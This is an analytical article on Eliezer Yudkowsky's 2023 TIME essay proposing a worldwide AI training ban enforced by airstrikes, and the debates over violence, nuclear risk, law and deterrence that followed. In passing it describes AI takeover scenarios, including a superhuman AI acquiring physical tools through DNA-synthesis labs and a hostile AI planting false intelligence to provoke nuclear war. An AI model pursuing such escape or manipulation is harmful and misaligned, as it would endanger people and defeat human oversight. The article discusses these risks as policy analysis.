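# Yudkowsky's 2023 statements on airstrikes against rogue datacenters and the risk of nuclear war

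## What Yudkowsky wrote in TIME and on Twitter

On 29 March 2023, TIME published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has spent two decades warning about artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on training the most powerful AI systems. He wanted governments to be ready to enforce the ban with airstrikes on datacenters in countries outside the agreement, and to accept some risk of nuclear war in doing so. Readers argued mainly over two sentences, which some took as a call for violence and others as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky answered both charges on Twitter over the following days.

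Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI has studied the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, according to The Decoder. In April 2022 he announced that MIRI's mission was now "Death With Dignity" and put humanity's chance of survival at 0%, according to a profile in TIME (2023). He no longer thought anyone would make advanced AI safe in time, so he began trying to persuade people not to build it, starting with a podcast appearance in February 2023.

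### The open letter he did not sign

The essay was a reply to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released earlier that month, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every key actor, and for governments to impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared, externally audited safety rules that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter said it was not calling for a halt to AI development in general.

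The Institute dates the letter 22 March, but it seems to have begun circulating widely only a week later. Stein-Perlman (2023) shared a link to it in *FLI open letter* in the early hours of 29 March, and Yudkowsky described it that day as "published today". Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories when it reported on his essay, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Institute's page now shows 31,810.

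Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that the six-month pause would be "an improvement on the margin" and that he respected everyone who had signed the letter calling for it. He refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for "too little to solve it". The signatories had written about AI that competes with humans at general tasks, but his concern was what happens once AI is smarter than humans. He wrote that he would back a plan under which a six-month pause was all that Earth needed to survive, but he knew of no such plan.

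### From extinction to a worldwide ban

His argument starts from the prediction that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. He thought people could in principle survive creating one, but that this would take precision, preparation and new scientific insights, and probably a different kind of AI from today's systems, which are made of "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". Without all that, he expected an AI that neither does what people want nor cares about them. He argued that it could kill people without hating them, because it could use the material they are made of for something else.

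He also did not think humanity could win a fight with such a system. He compared the contest to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player. He argued that the AI would not stay confined to computers for long, because laboratories already make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences, and an AI could use those laboratories to build its first tools in the physical world.

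Engineers normally learn from failures, but Yudkowsky argued that a failure with superhuman AI would leave nobody to learn from it, so the first critical attempt has to succeed. He saw no one preparing for that. He wrote that OpenAI's stated intention was to have a future AI do the work of making AI safe, and that DeepMind, the other leading laboratory, had "no plan at all".

Yudkowsky wrote that the field had taken more than sixty years to reach its 2023 abilities, and that making superhuman intelligence safe, in the minimal sense of not killing everyone, "could very reasonably take at least half that long". That would be at least thirty years, compared with the six months the letter proposed. He thought the laboratories would not stop by themselves in the meantime, since many researchers who feared a catastrophe also believed that others would carry on if they quit. In his view, outsiders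 had to solve this collective action problem for them.

Yudkowsky's case for making the ban indefinite rests on his thirty-year estimate, and his case for making it worldwide rests on his prediction of extinction. If a superhuman AI built in any country would kill people in every country, exempting even one would be enough to defeat the ban. He hedged the estimate but hardly hedged the prediction, even though he supported the prediction mostly with analogies and the one example of the protein laboratories. The essay is short, and it summarises views he had argued at length elsewhere. Still, a reader who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred might well favour a ban, and Yudkowsky gave such a reader no way to work out how much risk of war to accept for it.

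### The measures

A company produces a leading AI model through a *large training run*, a computation on thousands of chips. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and a large group of them, linked together in a datacenter, is a *GPU cluster*. Yudkowsky's *moratorium*, the indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, works by controlling this hardware. He proposed to:

- shut down all the large GPU clusters and all the large training runs;
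- set a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower it over the years;
- track every GPU sold;
- conclude immediate multinational agreements, so that the banned work does not move to another country;
- allow no exceptions, "including for governments or militaries".

The ceiling has to fall because more efficient algorithms let developers get the same abilities out of less computation, so a fixed limit would let through stronger systems every year. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the initial limit or for later ones. He considered one exemption, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet and not to the point where it could talk or plan, but he said he would drop it if it complicated matters at all. He also wrote that if the United States went first, China would need to see that the Americans were not seeking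 an advantage.

### The airstrike sentence

The threat of force ends the paragraph, directly after the call to track GPUs. It is a single conditional sentence, and its exact wording matters to what people later said about it.

- "If intelligence says": the evidence would come from intelligence services. Yudkowsky did not say how sure they would have to be, or whether any inspector, court or council would have to confirm their finding.
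- "a country outside the agreement": the target is a *non-signatory*, a country that has not joined. He did not discuss a member that cheats.
- "is building a GPU cluster": construction is enough. The allies could strike before a training run had started, which would make this a preventive strike, aimed at a future danger, and not a pre-emptive one against an imminent attack (though Yudkowsky himself later used the word "preemptively"). The adjective "large" is missing here, but since he wanted to close only large clusters at home, he can hardly have meant to attack small ones abroad.
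- "be less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the moratorium: this ranks two fears. It covers ordinary war between states, with nothing yet about nuclear weapons.
- "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike": he asked for willingness, under the condition just given. No moratorium existed in March 2023, so no datacenter then standing could have been in breach of one. He left "rogue" undefined, but in context it means a datacenter that holds a large GPU cluster in defiance of the moratorium.

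Yudkowsky did not name who would carry out the airstrikes in this sentence. He used imperatives without a subject, and only the references to intelligence reports and airstrikes make it clear that he was addressing governments. He also did not specify the type of weapon. Most people would take "airstrike" to mean conventional weapons, and Yudkowsky (2026) confirmed in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that he had meant a conventional attack.

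### The nuclear-risk sentence

In the next paragraph, Yudkowsky called on governments to make two positions "explicit in international diplomacy".

One of the two declarations is that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", meaning a war in which both sides use their nuclear weapons. The word "full" makes it the starker of the two. It compares outcomes and involves no action. Yudkowsky did not give the reason, but it is easy to infer that he expected superhuman AI to leave no survivors, while a nuclear war would probably leave some.

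The other is that "allied nuclear countries are willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange". Here Yudkowsky identifies the actors, the nuclear-armed members of the alliance. A government can run a risk of nuclear war without intending to fire a nuclear weapon, as governments on both sides did through most of the Cold War. But he did not say in the essay where the risk would come from or who would fire first.

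He added the condition "if that's what it takes", which limits the policy to cases where milder measures are not enough. But the stated goal is to lower the risk that anyone carries out large training runs, which would reduce the risk of extinction only indirectly. He also did not say how large the reduction must be to justify the allies accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Taken literally, even a slight reduction would qualify.

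The two sentences fit together in a scenario where a nuclear-armed non-signatory builds a large cluster and threatens to answer any attack on it with nuclear weapons. The allies destroy the cluster with conventional weapons anyway, at the risk that the country carries out its threat. Yudkowsky described this scenario on Twitter, where he said the nuclear exchange would be "initiated by the other country". In the essay, he had left readers to infer the connection.

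He also didn't specify other things that a government would need to settle before adopting such a policy: whether a warning, ultimatum or sanctions would come before a strike, how large a cluster must be to become a target, and how the allies would decide. Some of these omissions are to be expected in a magazine article written in a hurry. Yudkowsky recalled in 2026 that TIME had given him a single day. He also recalled thinking that he was putting the part about the airstrike "quite carefully". That sentence is fairly careful, since it includes a condition, a target and a means. He was less careful in the sentence about nuclear risk, where he could have ruled out the worst reading by specifying who would use nuclear weapons first.

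### The Twitter threads

The Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the TIME essay includes texts that Yudkowsky later posted on Twitter. In the text labelled 30 March, he denied that he had called for violence, arguing that lawful force, which states use under law or treaty, is different. In the text labelled 31 March, he denied having proposed nuclear strikes and explained whose nuclear weapons he had meant. He also conceded that most treaties bind only their signatories, cited a precedent for striking a country whether or not it had signed, and gave his view of the proposal's chances.

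The label "31 March" may be wrong. Twitter encodes the time of posting in each post's ID number. Removing the last 22 binary digits leaves a count of milliseconds from a fixed moment in November 2010. One reader complained that a republished version of the essay lacked "the final addendum" and linked to post 1642216007552106496, whose number works out to 17:23 UTC on 1 April. A second clue is a Community Note (a correction that Twitter users write for a misleading post) from the morning of 2 April, preserved in the Birdwatch Archive (2023). Its writer stated that Yudkowsky "does not call for nuclear strikes" and cited a post of his whose number works out to 18:38 UTC on 1 April.

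Time zones cannot explain the difference, because by then it was late morning on 1 April in California too. The forum's label may be a day early, or Yudkowsky may have made his denial on 31 March and returned to the subject the next day, and the note links to the later post. The numbers fit either account. The order of events is clearer. The essay appeared on 29 March, followed by the answer about violence and then the answer about nuclear weapons, which was public by the evening of 1 April at the latest.

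### A last resort he did not expect anyone to use

Yudkowsky had hinted in the essay that he thought the moratorium unlikely. If governments adopted it, he wrote, he and his partner would tell each other that "a miracle happened". On Twitter he wrote more bluntly, "I do not expect that policy proposal to be adopted" and "I expect that we all die." He called the proposal "horrible" and an "ultimate last resort", and said he had spent twenty years trying to make sure the world would have other options.

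He published the proposal anyway because he considered it extraordinary but not impossible. He thought a plan that needed every country to sign voluntarily was impossible, since a single refusal, for example by Russia, would defeat it. A coalition of nuclear powers that had decided it did not want to die could proceed without every signature, provided it was willing to destroy a non-signatory's cluster and face possible retaliation. He could not have cut the two disputed sentences to make the essay more palatable because, by his own reasoning, without the enforcement they described, any one country could have vetoed the moratorium by staying out of it.

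## Whether he called for violence or for nuclear strikes

Nobody disputes that Yudkowsky wanted governments to be ready to bomb a datacenter. Whether that amounts to a call for violence depends mostly on how one defines "violence". It is easier to answer whether he called for nuclear strikes, because that depends on what he wrote.

### Violence and lawful force

Yudkowsky had drawn the distinction he relied on before he wrote the essay, so he did not invent it to excuse the airstrike sentence. On 10 February 2023 he complained on Twitter that opponents were faking a story that people who work on AI safety advocate violence. When readers objected that he supported plenty of force himself, he explained that by "violence" he meant "individuals initiating force". He still wanted police officers to exist. He also favoured an international ban on research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and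 so accepted, in principle, military force to shut down laboratories doing it. He said he would back a treaty against large training runs too.

In the thread of 30 March, reprinted with the TIME essay, Yudkowsky began by conceding most of what his critics had said about force. He wrote that people who defy a law go to jail, and that guards shoot them if they try to escape. He also wrote that a treaty that works may require sanctions "that will starve families", or a war. He credited George Orwell and the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein with teaching him to admit this. Orwell thought that totalitarian governments won support for brutal policies by using vague words to hide the deaths. Heinlein thought it beneath a citizen's dignity to feel morally superior to the police and soldiers who carry guns to defend him. Yudkowsky added that threatening force and never having to use it is "not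 very morally distinct" from using it.

Yudkowsky denied that proposing a treaty backed by force was a call for violence. He argued that people who say they oppose violence usually mean unlawful force, not taxation or punching a mugger. He gave the example of a city councillor who enforces rules against new housing. He thinks such rules are wrong, and they rest on force like any others, but someone who shot the councillor and then said "They were being violent!" would be misusing the word. He did not claim that lawful force is always right or unlawful force always wrong, and he allowed that one can make a case for John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery. Critics could still argue that the treaty did not justify the force it might require, and he said he had been open about that force to help them make that argument.

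His defenders also argued that the force he proposed was conditional. Most people understand a call for violence as urging someone to commit an unlawful act or to start a particular fight now. Yudkowsky asked governments to agree on a rule and to use force as a last resort against whoever broke it. Governments also threaten bank robbers with force, and they do so to prevent robberies.

A commenter on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, rejected the argument that lawful force is not violence. The commenter wrote that a police officer who shoots someone may act legally and even morally, but the person is still dead, and that by the same argument the American bombing of Vietnam would count as non-violent. The commenter nonetheless sympathised with Yudkowsky for speaking plainly, reasoning that anyone who wants such a treaty to work supports violent enforcement if diplomacy fails.

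The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because people use "violence" in broader and narrower senses. Yudkowsky wrote of "a shooting war that kills people outright", and in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he described state force and private force as "two different shapes of violence". Someone who uses the word broadly can fairly say that he called for states to threaten violence. But the accusation is damaging mostly in the narrower sense, that he wanted somebody to go out and hurt people, and he did not call for that.

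### Solana's dilemma

Mike Solana, in *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, an article for his newsletter Pirate Wires, doubted that people who predict extinction mean it. He argued that if opponents of abortion really thought a clinic was murdering babies, they would be planting pipe bombs, and most of them don't. Yudkowsky, likewise, went on podcasts and showed no sign of arming himself against the engineers down the street. Solana still ended by telling him that he was going to get someone killed, because somebody less stable would take him at his word.

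Solana also changed the proposal. In his list of Yudkowsky's demands, the allies would "airstrike any country that attempts to build new GPU clusters", whereas Yudkowsky had written about destroying a datacenter.

The inference from belief in extinction to pipe bombs assumes that pipe bombs would help. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argued at length that they would not. If one company closed, its competitors would buy its unused chips, and if one researcher died before making the next advance, someone else would make a different one a few months later. He argued that only a ban that holds everywhere would prevent extinction, and that private individuals cannot impose one. He compared the idea to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which does not work however certain the parents are of the diagnosis. Someone can therefore sincerely expect extinction and have no reason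 to attack anybody. This does not answer the other half of Solana's dilemma, the prediction that a few unstable readers will turn to violence whether or not it makes sense.

Yudkowsky's argument also leaves open what he would think of private violence that did work. Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, a 2023 article by the philosopher Émile Torres, reports that he was asked whether he would have supported bombing the Wuhan pathogen laboratory in 2019. He put the chance that the laboratory had killed a few million people at roughly 50%. He said he would probably do it if he could do it secretly, and would then "throw up a lot". If people were going to see it, he thought it would not be worth the damage to his credibility on AI. Torres took this as proof that he gives mixed messages about violence. Yudkowsky was answering a hypothetical involving a time machine and was not discussing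 attacks on AI companies. Still, his answer is hard to reconcile with a flat rule against individuals initiating force, and his objection seems to rest at least partly on consequences.

### A country that never signed

The comparison with a city councillor works best when the person facing force is subject to the law, but a country that has not signed the treaty has never accepted the moratorium. Yudkowsky had conceded that most treaties do not bind outsiders, and he called it "extraordinary" for an alliance to declare that it would strike a non-signatory.

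International law is fairly clear that a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, a rule set out in Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). A treaty rule can come to bind outsiders as custom, but only if states in general come to follow it as law, which would not have happened with a new moratorium. The allies could not solve the problem by frightening the country into signing either, because under Article 52 a treaty is void if it was obtained by threatening or using force in breach of the principles of the United Nations Charter.

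Breaking the moratorium would not by itself make a country a lawful target. Under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, states must not threaten or use force against one another, with two main exceptions. A state may defend itself or an ally if an armed attack occurs, and the Security Council may authorise force against a threat to international peace.

Self-defence is a weak legal justification for such a strike. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but far fewer accept a preventive strike against a more distant danger. A half-built GPU cluster is not an armed attack, and its owners may intend no harm. A supporter of the moratorium could reply that the drafters of the UN Charter in 1945 never considered a machine that might kill everyone by accident, which is a good argument for changing the law but does not show that the strike would be lawful now. Yudkowsky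 offered Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent, but the Security Council unanimously condemned that strike, so it does not support the legal case either.

The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that if a use of force would be unlawful, so is a declared readiness to use it. Yudkowsky wanted the allies to announce their intentions well in advance. Unless they had a legal basis for the strike, the announcement itself would breach the UN Charter, even before any strike.

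That leaves the Security Council, which can impose duties on all states, whatever treaties they have signed. It did so in 2004, when it required them to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. It could declare large training runs a threat to peace, forbid them everywhere and authorise airstrikes on a rogue datacenter, which would make force against a non-signatory fully lawful. But each of the five permanent members can veto such a resolution, and one of them is Russia, Yudkowsky's example of a country that might refuse to join. A resolution against North Korea, his 2026 example, would be easier to pass, because all five voted for sanctions on its nuclear programme several times between 2006 and 2017.

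Yudkowsky seems to have had a looser idea of law in mind. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he described lawful force as force that people can predict and avoid, from a short list of sources whose rules they can learn. A published threat to destroy large clusters would fit this description, since a government could avoid attack by not building one. But so would almost any ultimatum, including an aggressor's demand for a province. One commenter agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but saw no argument for tying it to states. The commenter wrote that Parliament's force against Charles I in the English Civil War drew its legitimacy from norms that the Crown was violating.

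Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, used a stricter test in *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* (2023). For Ngo, lawful force comes from authorities that people generally converge on treating as legitimate, while unlawful force is unilateral and weakens everyone's ability to cooperate in avoiding violence. By that standard, a strike by an alliance that included the United States, China and most other countries would look much like law enforcement, but a strike by three or four allies would look like a war, even if they had announced it years before.

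Yudkowsky could fairly distinguish his proposal from terrorism, but he could not assume it was lawful. Bombing a non-signatory's datacenter without Security Council authorization would probably be illegal, so he would have to argue that it was justified anyway.

### Four claims about nuclear weapons

The argument over nuclear strikes ran together several claims that are easy to separate:

- *First use:* the allies should use nuclear weapons before the other side has done so.
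- *Threatening first use:* the allies should say that they will do this, in the hope of never having to.
- *Accepting a risk of retaliation:* the allies should act with conventional weapons even though the other side might answer with nuclear ones.
- *Ranking the outcomes:* a nuclear war would be less bad than human extinction.

In the TIME essay, Yudkowsky ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and called on allied nuclear countries to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange". He did not propose that they use nuclear weapons first or threaten to, but he did not rule it out in the essay either. He ruled it out within days, writing on Twitter that the taboo against first use "continues to make sense to me" and that he saw no reason to give it up in order to add "first use of GPU farms" to the list of forbidden things. He wrote that if he had meant that the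 allies should attack datacenters with nuclear weapons, he would have said so "in words, very clearly", because vagueness on such a subject is dangerous. In 2026 he called the taboo one of the great triumphs of the period since the Second World War.

His position does rely on nuclear deterrence. A nuclear exchange involves both sides firing, so if the other country fired first, the allies would presumably fire back. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he doubted that North Korea would answer an airstrike with a nuclear attack, because "that wouldn't end well for them". The allies would be deterring a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate, as nuclear powers routinely do, which is different from threatening to strike first.

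VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* shows how quickly the claims can be conflated. The headline is a fair, if blunt, version of Yudkowsky's ranking. But the article says he believes the world must "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". Yudkowsky did not write that, and readers could check because the article quotes both disputed passages. The reporter also imagined the United States and China bombing each other's datacenters, whereas Yudkowsky hoped both would join the agreement, and in his Twitter scenario they were allies facing Russia.

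VICE also made a better objection, that an American airstrike on China, or a Chinese one on a datacenter in San Antonio, "would start a war, full stop". If that is right, "some risk" greatly understates the policy's danger. One can criticize Yudkowsky for this without claiming that he made a nuclear threat.

Twitter users had the same argument. The note in the Birdwatch Archive that denied he had called for nuclear strikes was only a proposal, and the archive lists it as needing more ratings, so Twitter may never have displayed it. Its writer got the main point right but wrongly described the essay as an argument about research by Facebook and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, neither of whom Yudkowsky had mentioned. Later on 2 April, another user proposed a rival note in the Birdwatch Archive, arguing that no correction was needed. That user granted that Yudkowsky had written "airstrike"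 and not "nuke", but replied that "most countries capable of this level of computing are also nuclear powers", so any such attack would probably provoke a nuclear war. That risk is a reason to think the policy reckless, but it does not show that Yudkowsky called for nuclear strikes.

### The deleted tweet

Three days after the essay appeared, which would be 1 April, someone asked Yudkowsky on Twitter how many people are "allowed to die to prevent AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the full range of human mental abilities. According to Truthdig, he answered that there should be enough survivors, close enough together, to form "a viable reproductive population" with some margin, and that they should be able to keep feeding themselves. As long as that held, he said, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

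Yudkowsky later deleted the tweet. A LessWrong commenter reported that Yudkowsky had worried some people would take it as support for a nuclear first strike. The commenter had seen no evidence that he wanted one, but thought the tweet accurately showed that he would accept nuclear devastation to prevent AGI.

Critics argue, with some justification, that the tweet goes further than the essay. In the essay he asked governments to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange and gave no number of deaths, whereas in the tweet he accepted the deaths themselves, as long as the species survived. Torres calculated what this could allow, using estimates of a viable population that range from about 150 to 40,000 people. Even the higher figure would allow more than eight billion deaths.

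Another LessWrong reader replied that nuclear powers already accept this kind of bargain, because deterrence requires them to be ready for devastation. The first commenter answered that committing to a terrible act to prevent another is different from preferring the terrible outcome, and that Yudkowsky had expressed a preference.

That seems right, but the preference is only the extreme case of the essay's ranking, in which even a few thousand survivors are better than none. A government deciding whether to bomb a datacenter, though, would not know that the datacenter was going to kill everyone. It would be comparing one uncertain catastrophe with another, and the tweet doesn't help with that. If his answer is taken as a limit on how much harm a policy may do, it is appalling unless one is close to certain of extinction, as he was.

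Torres went further and argued that the distinction between nuclear and conventional first strikes hardly matters if the result is a nuclear war that kills more than eight billion people. But a nuclear first strike is itself a nuclear attack, whereas a conventional one leads to nuclear war only if the other government chooses to retaliate. However likely that is, a policy is not equivalent to its worst possible result. Truthdig also blurred the wording by saying that Yudkowsky would risk triggering a "full nuclear exchange", a phrase he had used only when ranking the outcomes.

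### How readers got from a risk to a first strike

Yudkowsky told his followers to put less trust in anyone who had said he wanted nuclear strikes. At least one of those people, a LessWrong reader, had made an honest mistake and withdrew the accusation after rereading the essay and finding that it proposed only airstrikes. Others may well have been dishonest.

Ngo offered an explanation that does not assume bad faith, based on a distinction from Chris Leong, another LessWrong writer. Under *decoupling norms*, people judge a claim apart from its possible implications, while under *contextualizing norms*, they expect the speaker to address those implications and find it careless or evasive not to. A philosopher can say that, all else equal, a child's accidental death is worse than the murder of an old person, without colleagues taking this as support for murder. Ngo thought that policy debates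 mostly follow contextualizing norms, so saying that one outcome is worse than another sounds like an offer to bring about the lesser evil.

The offer does not follow from thinking that a certain war would be the lesser evil. Someone who thinks so may still have a rule against starting wars, or may fear that endorsing one will make others more likely. They may also think that when many people reject their reasons, acting on them alone would betray cooperation. But a speaker with such reservations needs to state them, and Ngo advised people used to decoupling norms to take particular care in public.

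Ngo did not mention the TIME essay in the post, but commenters applied the post to Yudkowsky. It explains well why many people heard Yudkowsky's ranking as a willingness to cause a nuclear war. It explains less about his sentence on running "some risk", because that sentence was already a policy recommendation.

One commenter defended that sentence by saying that readers were supposed to interpret it using what they already knew about deterrence and red lines. The commenter argued that readers without this knowledge could not keep all the parts in mind and substituted something simpler and crazier, but that explaining the background would have required a short lecture on international relations in the essay. Another commenter pointed out that the sentence did not mention deterrence or red lines, and said that Yudkowsky's defenders were adding their own context just as his accusers were. Read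 literally, this commenter said, the sentence mentioned only a risk, without stating its size or origin.

A third, less forgiving reply was that most smart people who spent five minutes looking for the passages most likely to cause trouble would have picked out the ones about nuclear war, and that clearer wording would have taken little effort. The evidence favours this reply, since the five words Yudkowsky later added on Twitter, "initiated by the other country", would have fitted in the essay.

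## Whether the threat would work and could be justified

Yudkowsky made his fullest case for announcing the threat in the Twitter text labelled 31 March, which the forum reprinted with the TIME essay. He imagined that Britain, the United States and China had come to believe that large training runs carry some risk of killing everyone, and that Russia was building a large GPU cluster anyway. He argued that the three countries would not think it in their interest to let Russia go ahead, even if they knew for certain that Russia would respond to the cluster's destruction with nuclear weapons. So he thought they should make their intentions very clear "well in advance".

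As a set of premises, the argument runs:

1. A rogue datacenter may kill everyone on Earth.
2. Allies who believe this will destroy it, even if its owner threatens nuclear retaliation.
3. If governments are going to use force over something, it is safer to announce this beforehand than to leave the other side guessing.
4. So the allies should announce that they will strike.

Yudkowsky wanted to avoid a misunderstanding in which Russia expected its promise of nuclear retaliation to make the allies back down, while the allies thought they had to strike regardless. Russia would then build the cluster and the allies would bomb it, leading to a nuclear war that Russia could have avoided by not building. He therefore thought Russia needed to know what the allies believed about AI, even if they were wrong and the cluster was harmless, because they would act on that belief and bomb it.

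He also wrote that a lack of clarity of this kind "is how World War I and World War II both started", but this fits the first war better than the second. Germany may well have misjudged in 1914 whether Britain would fight. But Britain publicly guaranteed Poland's independence in March 1939, and Hitler invaded five months later, apparently doubting that the British would do much about it. A clear warning fails if the other side thinks it is a bluff. In *When Redlines Fail*, an article about American warnings to Russia over Ukraine, Altman and Powers (2022) did not want governments to give up red lines, but pointed out that an adversary can ignore one.

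The argument also assumes that the allies have already decided they would strike. It is a good reason for them to announce that decision, but not a reason to make it. Most of the objections concern the decision itself.

### A Chinese ultimatum to the United States

The most detailed objections came from titotal (2023), a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy* ("x-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival). The post appeared on 30 March, before Yudkowsky published the Russia example. In it, titotal accepted that the policy might make sense for someone as sure of extinction as Yudkowsky, but was writing for the many forum readers who were much less sure.

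titotal's post imagined Xi Jinping declaring AI an imminent threat to humanity and giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or China would launch airstrikes on datacenters in Silicon Valley. titotal put the chance that the Americans would comply at under 1%. In titotal's view, they would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in once would invite more ultimatums from China and from every other country that saw the method work. They would be more likely to speed up their AI research, hoping to find a defence against nuclear weapons, and to care less about safety. They would probably also hide datacenters where airstrikes could not reach them. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down or risk starting a nuclear war.

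The commenter RobertM replied that titotal was describing blackmail, and that the treaty would be different. A successful blackmailer makes further demands, whereas the allies would want only a world without datacenters able to do large training runs. RobertM admitted that the other side might not understand this. But he argued that if such a treaty had passed, people in power would already have changed their minds about AI, and they might see that the allies wanted nothing more.

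The ultimatum scenario leaves out the fact that, under the moratorium, the allies would have shut down their own large clusters first. They would be asking Russia to give up only what they had already given up, which should make the demand easier to accept than China's demand on OpenAI.

The target would still find it hard to tell whether a threat came from fear of AI or from rivalry. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the American think tank CNAS, urges the US government to rehearse when and how it might intervene against a Chinese AGI project, and to prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews 2025 work on deterrence in which states likewise attack datacenters because they fear a rival's superiority. A Chinese or Russian official who had read such proposals would have good reason to doubt that an American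 threat was meant to save humanity.

In reply to RobertM, titotal conceded that the threat might work after a disaster. If an AI trained on a GPT-4-sized cluster had already killed millions of people, both sides might consider clusters worse than nuclear weapons, and a country might accept that others would bomb one. Without such a disaster, or if the case against clusters seemed flimsy, the threat would be no better than China's ultimatum. This distinction is fair, because the threat's success depends more on whether the threatened country shares the allies' fear than on how clearly they state the threat.

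### Sanctions and chip controls

A world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have many other options. titotal suggested spending billions or even trillions on making AI safe, and dealing with a holdout by imposing sanctions, cutting off its internet access or stopping its supply of chips. Extinction would also be less likely in such a world than it is now, which would further weaken the case for a strike.

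Yudkowsky's defenders mostly agreed on the order in which governments would act. Daniel_Eth, another commenter, told titotal that he had read the essay as saying governments would ask nicely, then use diplomacy, then sanctions, then military threats, which they would carry out only if everything else had failed. RobertM added that the last step gives the milder ones their force, since everyone negotiating knows what happens if talks break down.

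That is true of some negotiations, but another reader pointed out that countries enforce most treaties without any prospect of war, by imposing sanctions or by no longer complying themselves. The second method wouldn't work here, because if Russia builds a cluster, the allies can hardly punish it by building their own.

So the disagreement is about one clause. titotal asked readers to compare two treaties, identical except that one includes bombing datacenters in nuclear-armed countries. They differ only when a nuclear-armed country starts building a cluster and nothing milder has stopped it. Supporters of the clause think the world should then risk a nuclear war to stop the cluster, while opponents think it should tolerate it. UriKatz, who commented in May, thought a treaty could openly rule out starting a nuclear war over AI and still have plenty of means of enforcement. That seems right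 for countries that depend on imported chips, but it is much less clear for a country that can make its own.

### A harmless datacenter and a false report

The moral objection in the post concerned a poor country. If Uganda tried to build an AI to find a cure for a disease that was plaguing its people, foreigners with whom it had signed no treaty would order it to stop and bomb it if it refused. titotal thought this wrong even if the foreigners offered compensation. (The exemption for biology that Yudkowsky was ready to drop might have covered such a project.)

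RobertM answered that nobody may force others to play Russian roulette. If informed people agreed that advanced AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone, a good motive would not entitle Uganda to take that chance with other people's lives. RobertM also thought the case too unlikely to matter much, because few countries would build a datacenter that they knew others would bomb. Another commenter, Larks, compared the treaty to the law against murder, which armed police enforce. David Mathers objected that this reasoning would justify state violence against any threat, and that titotal had argued against this particular policy, not all use of force.

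The roulette argument is strong if the 10% figure is right, but weak if the true figure for one medical datacenter is one in a million. Uganda has no nuclear weapons, so the case where a strike looks most like bullying also carries the least risk of nuclear war. The two main objections to the policy therefore do not both apply at full strength to any single strike.

A strike could also follow from a mistake. titotal imagined a hostile AI spreading false evidence of hidden Russian clusters, much as false claims about weapons of mass destruction preceded the Iraq war, so that the great powers would destroy each other. RobertM and Daniel_Eth found this far-fetched because an AI able to outwit all of humanity would hardly need a nuclear war, and the war would damage things the AI relied on.

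They were probably right about the hostile AI, but a false report can arise without one. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, CNN revealed (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). According to Biddle (2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*), an analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Officials found the error shortly before the planned operation (Mehta, 2026, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*).

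Yudkowsky set no standard of proof for reports of a rogue datacenter. A datacenter takes months to build, so governments would have more time to check a report than they have with a ship at sea, and an innocent country could invite inspectors. But the United States and Britain invaded Iraq four months after it let inspectors back in during 2002.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation helps to show where the two sides differ. The numbers are invented for illustration and are nobody's estimates. Let:

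- *q* be the chance that the datacenter causes extinction if nobody stops it;
- *c* be the chance that the threat alone suffices;
- *e* be the chance that a strike ends the danger;
- *r* be the chance that a strike starts a nuclear war;
- *k* be how bad that war would be, if extinction counts as 1.

If the threat works, the allies remove a risk of size *q* without firing a shot. If it fails, they strike, which removes *eq* of the risk on average and adds an expected loss of *rk*. Compared with doing nothing, the net benefit of the threat is therefore roughly

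*cq* + (1 − *c*)(*eq* − *rk*).

With *r* = 0.2, *k* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.3, this gives:

| Chance of extinction (*q*) | Threat works 1% of the time | Threat works 50% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | −0.118 | −0.059 |
| 0.1 | −0.088 | +0.005 |
| 0.99 | +0.185 | +0.584 |

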